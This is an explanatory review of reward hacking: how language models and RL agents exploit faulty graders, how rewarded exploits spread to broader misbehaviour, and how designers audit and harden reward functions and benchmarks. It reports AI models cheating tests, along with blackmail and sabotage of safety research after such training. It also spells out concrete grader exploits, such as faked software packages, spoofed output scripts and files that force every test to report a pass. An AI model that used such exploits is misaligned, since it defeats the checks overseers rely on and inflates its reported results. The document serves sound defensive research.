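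Four pairs of models with published weights, one of them DeepSeek V3 and its successor R1, gave the clearest result. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, such as mathematics and programming. The second model used loopholes more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A rate of 10%, for example, would rise to 13.2% at the low end and 27% at the high end. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

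One explanation is that the models had been rewarded for exploits during that training and kept exploiting loopholes afterwards. Another is that they had become more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some earlier models struggled in the complicated settings and could not reach the loophole. The researchers had no access to the training records of the leading commercial models, so they could not separate the effect of rewarded exploits from that of a general style of reasoning.

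Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort used loopholes more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models used loopholes at or near their highest rate with no reasoning at all, so loophole use does not simply rise with reasoning.

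The researchers also tried two kinds of instruction. Telling the models to skip a task they could not solve brought the rate of invented answers in the data-entry setting below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%, but it worked less well in the coding settings. Naming the specific loophole and telling the model not to use it reduced the overall rate of loophole use for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This instruction nearly eliminated loophole use in the sales setting but made much less difference in the coding settings. In practice, a designer could rarely write such an instruction, because it requires knowing the loophole in advance.

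Some of the settings are also ambiguous. In one, the prompt states that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that picks that answer may be gaming the test, or it may be following a reasonable interpretation of what the user wants. The model's behavior in the data-entry setting is harder to excuse, since few people who ask for a summary would want one of an article that does not exist.

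### What an agent learns from a rewarded exploit

Once training has rewarded an exploit, closing the loophole may not return the model to its earlier state. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests that contained three loopholes, and regularly questioned it about a fixed set of sample solutions. The model began to judge whether a solution was correct around step 27. It could predict whether the tests would accept a solution around step 47, and explain how to exploit the difference around step 103. Exploits reached a quarter of its attempts only at about step 164.

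Beigi and colleagues then copied the model at about step 180 and continued its training with different graders. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one, which accounted for at least 85% of its exploits. A reliable grader reduced exploits from 40% of attempts to 3%. But when they brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, exploits rose above a quarter of attempts within 22 steps. Training with the reliable grader had suppressed the behaviour without removing the ability, though longer training might have weakened it further.

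A model might also learn something more general than one exploit. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it forms an idea of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The company reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A reward-seeking model could look for loopholes in tasks unlike any it had trained on.

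In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with tests that were easy to cheat. One exploit ended the program with a success signal before any test had run. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

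### Permission to exploit

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a method known as *inoculation prompting*, in which they added an instruction during training that presented exploiting the tests as acceptable. With this instruction, the models still learned to exploit the tests, but they did not go on to misbehave elsewhere.

It may work because models have learned from ordinary text that cheating goes together with other bad conduct. Rewarding a model for an exploit it takes to be forbidden may therefore strengthen the other bad conduct too, but if the instruction permits the exploit, the same action is compatible with being a helpful assistant.

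Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. They then placed the model in situations where it could misbehave, for instance by using blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but with the permissive instruction it stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to exploit anything.

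They also tested whether giving a model the permission earlier would make it carry over to later training that the developer did not control. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting tests as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to express this view and defended it in debates, but it still misbehaved after learning to exploit the tests. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without documents or permission. The technique did work when the documents linked exploits to ethical positions that the model had not previously associated with them. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents create new associations more easily than they override old ones. The result also suggests that what a model says about its own views is not a reliable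 test of such a remedy.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute had less clear results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to exploit the tests, but how much they misbehaved beyond the tests varied. In one scenario, a trading assistant can expand its own role by accusing a colleague of a rule violation it made up. One model with 7 billion parameters did this in 65% of trials, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the scenarios was only 12.8%. Many other runs had much lower averages. According to Jose and Stastny, these researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The reason may be that too little misbehaviour had spread for the prompting to reduce it measurably.

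Golechha and colleagues also noticed that models trained with a strong Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages a model from departing from its starting point, still learned to exploit the tests. These models misbehaved less in other situations, but they more often wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly. This would have made the exploits harder to notice for anyone who relied on reading that reasoning.

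Inoculation prompting can also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad conduct, such as insecure code or obvious lies, together with an instruction that made the conduct acceptable. The models answered standard test questions normally but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite of that instruction. The effect was smaller but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Both conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, which these experiments did not use, so the size of the effect in real training is uncertain.

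Under the permissive instruction, the model also still exploits the tests instead of doing the programming task. Jose and Stastny add that the instruction can make a model learn the exploit faster. Exposure would explain this if permission leads the policy to try exploits more often. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models. After its models breached outside organisations during security tests in 2026, Anthropic said that it had also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

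## Checking a reward function before training

If designers find a loophole before training, they don't have to undo what an agent has learned from it. They can find some loopholes by calculation, because a reward function is a formula and they can work out what reward it would give for an imagined run. Many published reward functions fail even the simplest of these checks, which require only a calculator.

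### Which outcomes score the same

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 50 for a crash. A 100 km trip that is certain to end in a crash scores 100 − 50 = 50, while a car that stays parked scores 0. Almost anyone would leave the car parked, but the reward function ranks the trip higher.

A quick way to find such faults is to check which outcomes get equal scores. Here, a 50 km drive that ends in a crash scores the same as staying parked, so driving scores better than parking for any car that averages more than 50 km per crash. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to set the penalty at a million points.

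Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turn this question into a procedure. The designer imagines a parked car, a successful trip and a trip that ends in a crash halfway, works out the return G of each, and solves for p in

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The designer finds p, the share of trips that must succeed for driving and staying parked to score the same, and then compares the implied crash rate with the risk that people accept.

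One published reward function for crossing road junctions deducts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful turn takes 4 seconds and scores 0.8, and that a crash halfway scores −10.1. Driving therefore scores the same on average as waiting when p, the share of turns that succeed, is 9.1/10.9, or 83%, which is about five successful turns per crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so driving scores better than waiting for a car that averages more than about 110 metres between crashes.

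Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and analysed ten in detail. Nine of the ten allowed a comparison between crashing halfway through a trip and staying parked, and in seven of those the crash scored higher. One of the seven was for a racing game, where the standards of real roads don't apply. Under the stricter of the remaining two reward functions, driving and staying parked score equally at about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate the researchers estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. In the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, a metre of progress adds 1 point and total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002.

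These figures don't predict how often a trained car will crash, because a crash usually ends the run and the car also loses the reward for the rest of the trip. With the CARLA reward, a successful kilometre scores about 1,003 and a crash halfway about 501, so safe driving still scores best. The fault matters when the car cannot drive safely and should stay where it is, for example in a storm.

Designers also have a reason to keep the penalty low, because an agent that crashes constantly early in training may learn not to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. They propose finding that value by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

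Comparing outcomes with equal scores can reveal faults unrelated to crashes. A reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the others. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. The same comparison can reveal faults in graders. GenProg's broken sorting program passed a test that gave full marks to both an empty list and a correctly sorted one, which someone could have noticed before the search began.

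### Loops that pay

Suppose a robot starts ten steps from its goal and receives a bonus of 1 for each step towards it, with no penalty for stepping back. Walking straight to the goal earns 10, but stepping back and forth for 100 steps earns 50. To look for such faults, a designer can take any sequence of actions that ends where it began and add up the rewards. If the total is positive, an agent can collect it repeatedly. On a small map, a program can search for these loops, but a person still has to decide which of them are wrong, because some tasks, such as patrolling, require the robot to repeat a loop.

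Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Adding bonuses to guide an agent towards its task is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its *potential*, and pays a bonus for moving from state s to state s′ of

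F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the walking robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and leave out discounting, so that γ is 1. A step towards the goal then earns 1 and a step back costs 1, and going to and fro earns nothing. Over a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T, the bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. With discounting, the first term shrinks to nothing in a long run. The second depends only on where the robot started, so every policy gets the same total and the best policy stays the best.

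The condition is also necessary. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy in some environment. The robot arm that stacked bricks earned 0.25 for every step in which the brick counted as lifted, which is not a difference in potential. In the potential-based form without discounting, the arm would earn 0.25 once for lifting the brick and lose it if it dropped the brick. Flipping the brick and leaving it there would earn 0.25 in total instead of as much as 37.5.

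Potential-based shaping doesn't fix faults in the original reward. It preserves the best policy under that reward, so the CoastRunners boat would still earn the most by circling. If runs can stop in different places, the first term in the sum may not vanish, and the designer has to give all the end states the same potential. A bad potential can also mislead the agent early in training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of future reward include the potentials. The bonuses therefore act as a first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if it is wrong.

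Designers often add bonuses without any such guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and are confident that 13 of them rewarded a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as the result. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none separated these bonuses from the true reward or discussed whether the bonuses were safe. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

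### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer may want to know whether two candidate rewards, or a written reward and one learned from people's judgements, differ in any way that matters. Training an agent on each can miss a difference. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

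Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't help much either, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a large difference but leaves the ranking unchanged. Multiplying them all by 0.001 or by −0.001 gives two rewards with nearly identical values that rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), ignores differences of scale and potential-based shaping. It first converts each reward R to a standard form,

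C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If somebody has raised the potential of state s by 5, the first term falls by 5 and the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by 5, so the shaping cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

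√((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits how much true reward a designer can lose by optimising the wrong one, even in an untested environment. This guarantee requires the sample to include the transitions that the optimised policies make. They tested this in a maze where an agent had to get around a wall to a goal. They measured the distance from the true reward to five other rewards, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two, and then trained agents on each reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.19.

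| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
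| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance predicted which would train good agents. The researchers designed the last reward in the table to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot across the wall from the agent and off the route to the goal, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely went there and the expert almost never did, so with samples from either policy alone, the reward with the worst loophole appeared to have the smallest error. Mixing the two policies revealed the loophole because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random moves led off the route. A designer who doesn't know where a loophole is may not think of a sample that reaches it.

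EPIC is designed to ignore how the environment responds to actions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) includes this information. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 2 in the first room and 0 in the second has the same average as a reward of 1 in either, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically. STARC metrics give them a distance of 0, but EPIC may not. If the environment changed so that the action always led to the second room, the two reward functions would no longer agree. STARC therefore suits a known environment, while EPIC suits one that may change.

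The theorem on hackable rewards shows only whether two rewards ever rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. A STARC distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from such a reversal, so a small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones.

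Both measures need a second reward to compare with. Designers would most like to use the true reward, but if they could write it down, they would train on it. Gleave and colleagues accept that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest learning rewards by several methods and trusting the largest group that agree. This is reasonable when the methods make different mistakes, but not when they all learned from the same mistaken people, such as those who approved of the hovering robot hand. More modestly, designers can compare a reward before and after an edit to see whether the edit changed anything that affects behaviour.

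### The written reward as evidence

Without the true reward, a designer can still ask what the written one reveals about it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations:

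P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose Alice can write a reward that penalises grass or one that ignores it, and β is 1. If she dislikes grass, the first reward leads to behaviour worth 5 to her and the second to behaviour worth 3, so she writes the first with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%. If she doesn't mind grass, detours around it are a waste and the values are 4 and 5, so she writes the first with probability of only 27%. If the robot initially considers it equally likely that she dislikes grass or doesn't mind it, then after receiving the first reward it should be 77% confident that she dislikes grass.

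Suppose we want to know whether Alice minds lava, but the training environment had none. Any reward would lead to behaviour in that environment that is worth the same to her whether or not she minds lava, so the written reward provides no evidence either way. If it assigns lava a value of 0, the robot should still treat lava's true value to Alice as unknown.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava. A cautious robot sampled possible true rewards from the inference and chose the path with the best worst-case result across them, so it went around. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but on the test maps lava registered as the goal on one sensor and as grass on the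 other. The cautious robot headed for a goal that registered on both. It also avoided lava when it had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and goals. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a goal, which misled the literal robot, and the cautious robot did worse because its inference had to rely on the classifier's labels.

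A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. A Go program with the same caution would have avoided Move 37 if nobody had thought of such a move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The inference also works only if the set of possible rewards includes one close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no simple weighting of those values would match what Alice wants. The designers in these experiments were also simulated.

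A designer can apply the same reasoning by hand by listing the situations they considered when writing the reward function and treating the rewards it assigns in any other situation as guesses.

### How experts tune rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

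The researchers used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function in this world assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues first trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions under different settings of one learning algorithm, then ranked the reward functions by the agents' true scores. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Over 1,000 further trials, one reward function produced a total score of about 94,000 with the lower discount factor and about 13,000 with the higher one. A reward function may therefore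 work well in a trial because of that trial's settings.

They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Rewarding the true score directly would have worked, but 97% added shaping.

Of the rewards participants submitted, 83% made the right policy optimal when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% also did so when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, so they could see a good result on an easy layout and never learn that the reward failed on a harder one. Inverse reward design assumes a designer like this, whose reward is reliable only in the situations where it was tried.

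Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the 22 participants they could assess had overfitted their reward, meaning that they had discarded a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did clearly better than the one they submitted. This evidence is weaker because the threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 points out of a possible million, and with three algorithms and several discarded rewards per person, some of the differences could be due to chance. Others were too large for that, as when one participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

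The interviews suggest why so many rewards were wrong. Most participants (83%) chose each number by asking how good it was to be in that state, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, −1 to being both, which they considered worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 on almost every step without eating. The participant could have found this without training an agent, by comparing the total reward for a long stay at the water with the total for a trip to the food and back.

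## Attacking environments and graders to find loopholes

Adding up rewards by hand works when the reward is a short formula. But the grader of a software task is usually a collection of test scripts, which often run on the same computer that the agent controls. Nobody can work out on paper everything an agent might do to make those tests pass. Developers can instead have other agents attack the grader, then fix the loopholes those agents exploit.

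Much of this work concerns *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what models can do. Developers train models on the same kinds of tasks, so an exploit that inflates a benchmark score could also earn reward during training.

### Passing a task without doing it

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues tested 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for each task and told them to find a shortcut that would pass without doing the work. The models could not read the grader's code.

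The models passed in 4,848 attempts. A judge model classed 75% of these as exploits, which affected 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The other quarter were honest solutions, even though the models were told to cheat. The researchers checked the first 49 of the 323 tasks by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them. They published the 323 tasks, with 3,632 recorded exploits, as a data set called Terminal Wrench.

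The 16% figure probably underestimates the share of tasks with loopholes, since it counts only what three models found without seeing the grader. It also doesn't measure how often models would cheat without being told to.

One of the 323 tasks asks the agent to set up a virtual display, software that stands in for a monitor, so that a server can take screenshots at three screen sizes. Agents found three independent ways to pass without setting one up:

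- They installed empty software packages under the required names.
- They started a dummy process that looked like the display software in the list of running programs.
- They replaced the command that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected answers.

Checking that the reporting command is genuine would stop only the last of these. Someone who saw one exploit, repaired the grader, and confirmed that the exploit no longer worked could easily believe the task was secure.

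### Where graders are weak

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews past cases of reward hacking in benchmarks and sorts the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the environment in which the grader runs |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
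| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent supplied |
| Prompt injection | Text in an answer can sway a language model acting as judge |
| Weak string matching | An answer can pass by containing the expected words |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The grader checks for something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
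| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require |

The older cases fit this list well. The program that deleted the files with the correct answers exploited an isolation failure, and GenProg's empty-list solution exploited a gap in the evaluation logic.

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first identifies how the grader works and where it depends on something that a tested model could change. It then looks for the eight classes of flaw and builds a working exploit. BenchJack can read the grader's code, unlike the attackers in the audit of 1,968 tasks, but its exploits may use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal test.

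BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. Most affect either one task or every task in the benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough for a near-perfect score. For example, in SWE-bench, which asks models to repair faults in real software projects, a submission could include an extra file that made the test program report every test as passed.

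### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues automate the repairs as well as the attacks. Their *hacker-fixer loop* gives three roles to language models, each working in its own isolated environment:

1. The *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round, and later attempts can draw on the record of earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends and counts the grader as robust against this hacker.
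2. The *fixer* studies a successful exploit and edits the grader to reject it. If the fixer decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it leaves the grader alone.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly under the edited grader. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

Without the solver, the fixer could stop every exploit by rejecting every submission. Zhong and colleagues saw something close to this on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Its grader checks that a program gives the right output and then measures how much faster it runs than a reference program. To save computing time, the researchers replaced the solver with a stored reference solution. This solution didn't use a standard function for loading custom code, even though the task instructions showed it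 as the normal way to write an answer. The fixer blocked that function along with the exploits, and because the stored solution still passed, the loop kept the edits.

The finished grader rejected all 99 honest solutions that two stronger models had written, while the original grader had accepted more than 90% of them. In one late round, the fixer happened to test its own work, noticed the fault and corrected it, but it later reintroduced the fault by copying repairs from other tasks. The researchers then showed the fixer some honest solutions that the grader had rejected and had it relax the excessive checks. After that, the grader accepted honest work about as often as the original had.

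A solver model would probably have caught this fault, because different honest attempts use different methods. But each edit needs only one honest attempt to pass the new checks, which shows that one method still works. A valid solution as unusual as Move 37 could fail those checks without anybody noticing.

### Tests against stronger models

The hacker in this loop can also read the grader's code, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs through a common pool. Sharing was particularly useful on KernelBench, where the tasks have the same grader. Every repair in the first task's finished grader came from a fixer working on one of 13 other tasks.

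Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the finished grader with attacks by two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which could read the grader's code. For some attacks, the model received a hint that described one of 15 published exploits. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions that the grader accepted.

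| KernelBench grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | Honest work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% |
| Hacker can't read grader, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 61% | 98% |
| Hacker can't read grader, sharing | 6% | 0% | 6% | 98% |
| Hacker reads grader, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Hacker reads grader, sharing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

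The last row describes the grader after the researchers relaxed its excessive checks. The fall from 62% to 0% is impressive, particularly because the published exploits came from people and several models. The result also shows that a weaker model can build defences that hold against stronger ones if it has more information than they do.

The grader may still have loopholes. The researchers collected the attacks once and submitted the same programs to every version of the grader, so no attacker could adapt to the new checks. The loop's own hacker, which could read the grader, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after about a day.

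Results were weaker on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers many kinds of command-line work. Here the loop used a solver model throughout, and the hints described eight exploits that human researchers had proposed.

| Terminal Bench | Original graders | Hardened graders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with hints that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Tasks on which at least one of three attacks without hints succeeded | 56% | 30% |
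| Honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so repairing one grader helps the others less. The hardened graders also rejected more of the honest attempts. Some of those attempts may have been wrong and passed originally only because the tests were weak, but others were good. For example, on a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared a solution's intermediate values with one particular set. This stopped hackers from faking a success signal, but it also rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the model.

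### Flaws that patches could not mend

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. They then ran BenchJack on the patched versions to look for new exploits, and found that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

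The four benchmarks that stayed secure were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attacks and patches brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. According to Wang and colleagues, these benchmarks keep the agent well separated from the grader, score by fixed rules and read the agent's output in a structured format.

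In the weaker benchmarks, the agent and the grader share an environment or even a single running program. A patch can add another check there, but the agent may be able to alter that check too. Fixing this requires redesigning the benchmark so that the grader runs somewhere the agent cannot reach.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a team of up to nine agents with administrator rights on the computers they used. The researchers considered comparing the checking tools with stored fingerprints to see whether an agent had replaced them, but rejected this as circular because the program that computes the fingerprints would run on the same computer. Instead, they treat everything on the agents' computer as untrustworthy. They keep reference answers on a separate server, send hidden tests only when grading starts, and have the server check from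 outside for changed files.

Some tasks can't be graded adequately from inside the environment where the agent does them. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. The tests run in a container, an isolated part of a computer with no access to the underlying disk, so a file the agent overwrote looks the same as one it only deleted.

### What developers found during training

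Three developers have described how they attack and repair their training environments. These are their own accounts, and the figures include only the exploits they noticed.

When Xiaomi prepared programming tasks for reinforcement learning (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026), the main danger was that the model could find a published fix, for instance in a newer release of the same software, and copy it. Xiaomi removed leftover files that gave away solutions, blocked access to outside sources of the fix, and then had an agent attack the environments. The agent started from exploits seen in early experiments and found many others that nobody had observed in training. After Xiaomi closed these, the agent found more, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could not find an exploit in any environment.

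Xiaomi still audited the training run, because a policy that keeps changing may find shortcuts that the attacker missed. It reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, and that it set their reward to zero. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 exploits per step. Rewarding that many could have reinforced a lot of unwanted behaviour.

The company AfterQuery keeps a permanent record of past exploits. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) describe a simulated online clothes shop that an agent runs for at least 30 days. They audited 756 early trials and searched the simulator's code for further exploits. In one exploit, an agent could attend 5 of 60 working periods, quit and still receive full marks for attendance, because the score counted only the periods it had played. In another, the agent got full credit for handling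 a return even if it refunded only 80% of the customer's money.

The researchers closed each loophole and wrote a test to detect its return. They also wrote an "exploiter", a fixed program that tries every exploit in the catalogue, and they run it whenever they recalibrate the scores. It now averages 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for fixed programs that run the shop without exploits. These checks protect well against the return of old faults, but the exploiter can only try exploits that somebody has already found.

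Zarov and colleagues also audited their environments before training, but they write that the real test came when increasingly capable teams of agents were trying to maximise reward. Every one to three days, they examined 10,000 to 100,000 recorded sessions. By the end of the run, they had made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. Some of these fixes dealt with crashes or faulty tasks rather than exploits. In 60 environments, the agents could see some form of the reference answer, often in an error message or in the feedback on a failed attempt. The researchers discovered many kinds of fault by watching the agents before they spotted them in the code.

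One useful warning sign was a large group of sessions with exactly the same score. In an environment where agents had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, 53 of 225 sessions ended on 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest result. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned this score because so many of the tests expected an error. Zarov and colleagues now check that trivial strategies, such as always giving the same answer, score close to zero. A designer can do this before training.

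When one exploit was blocked, agents often found another. In a real training run, after the researchers removed later versions of the code from one set of programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions turned to the nearest unblocked strategy and downloaded the project or its published fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

In another example, agents had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. One agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for the practice programs and stored them in a table. The grader already changed the names and spacing in the programs to prevent this, but the table ignored both, so the agent matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with a best honest score of 289. Deeper changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time.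 Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every test, which makes a table of old answers useless.

### Graders that reject correct work

Every extra check can also make a grader fail an honest solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents how common such errors can be, even in a carefully checked benchmark. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from a larger set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. In the new audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

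They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the implementation that the problem did not require. One set of tests called a function by a name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description explained a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
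- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

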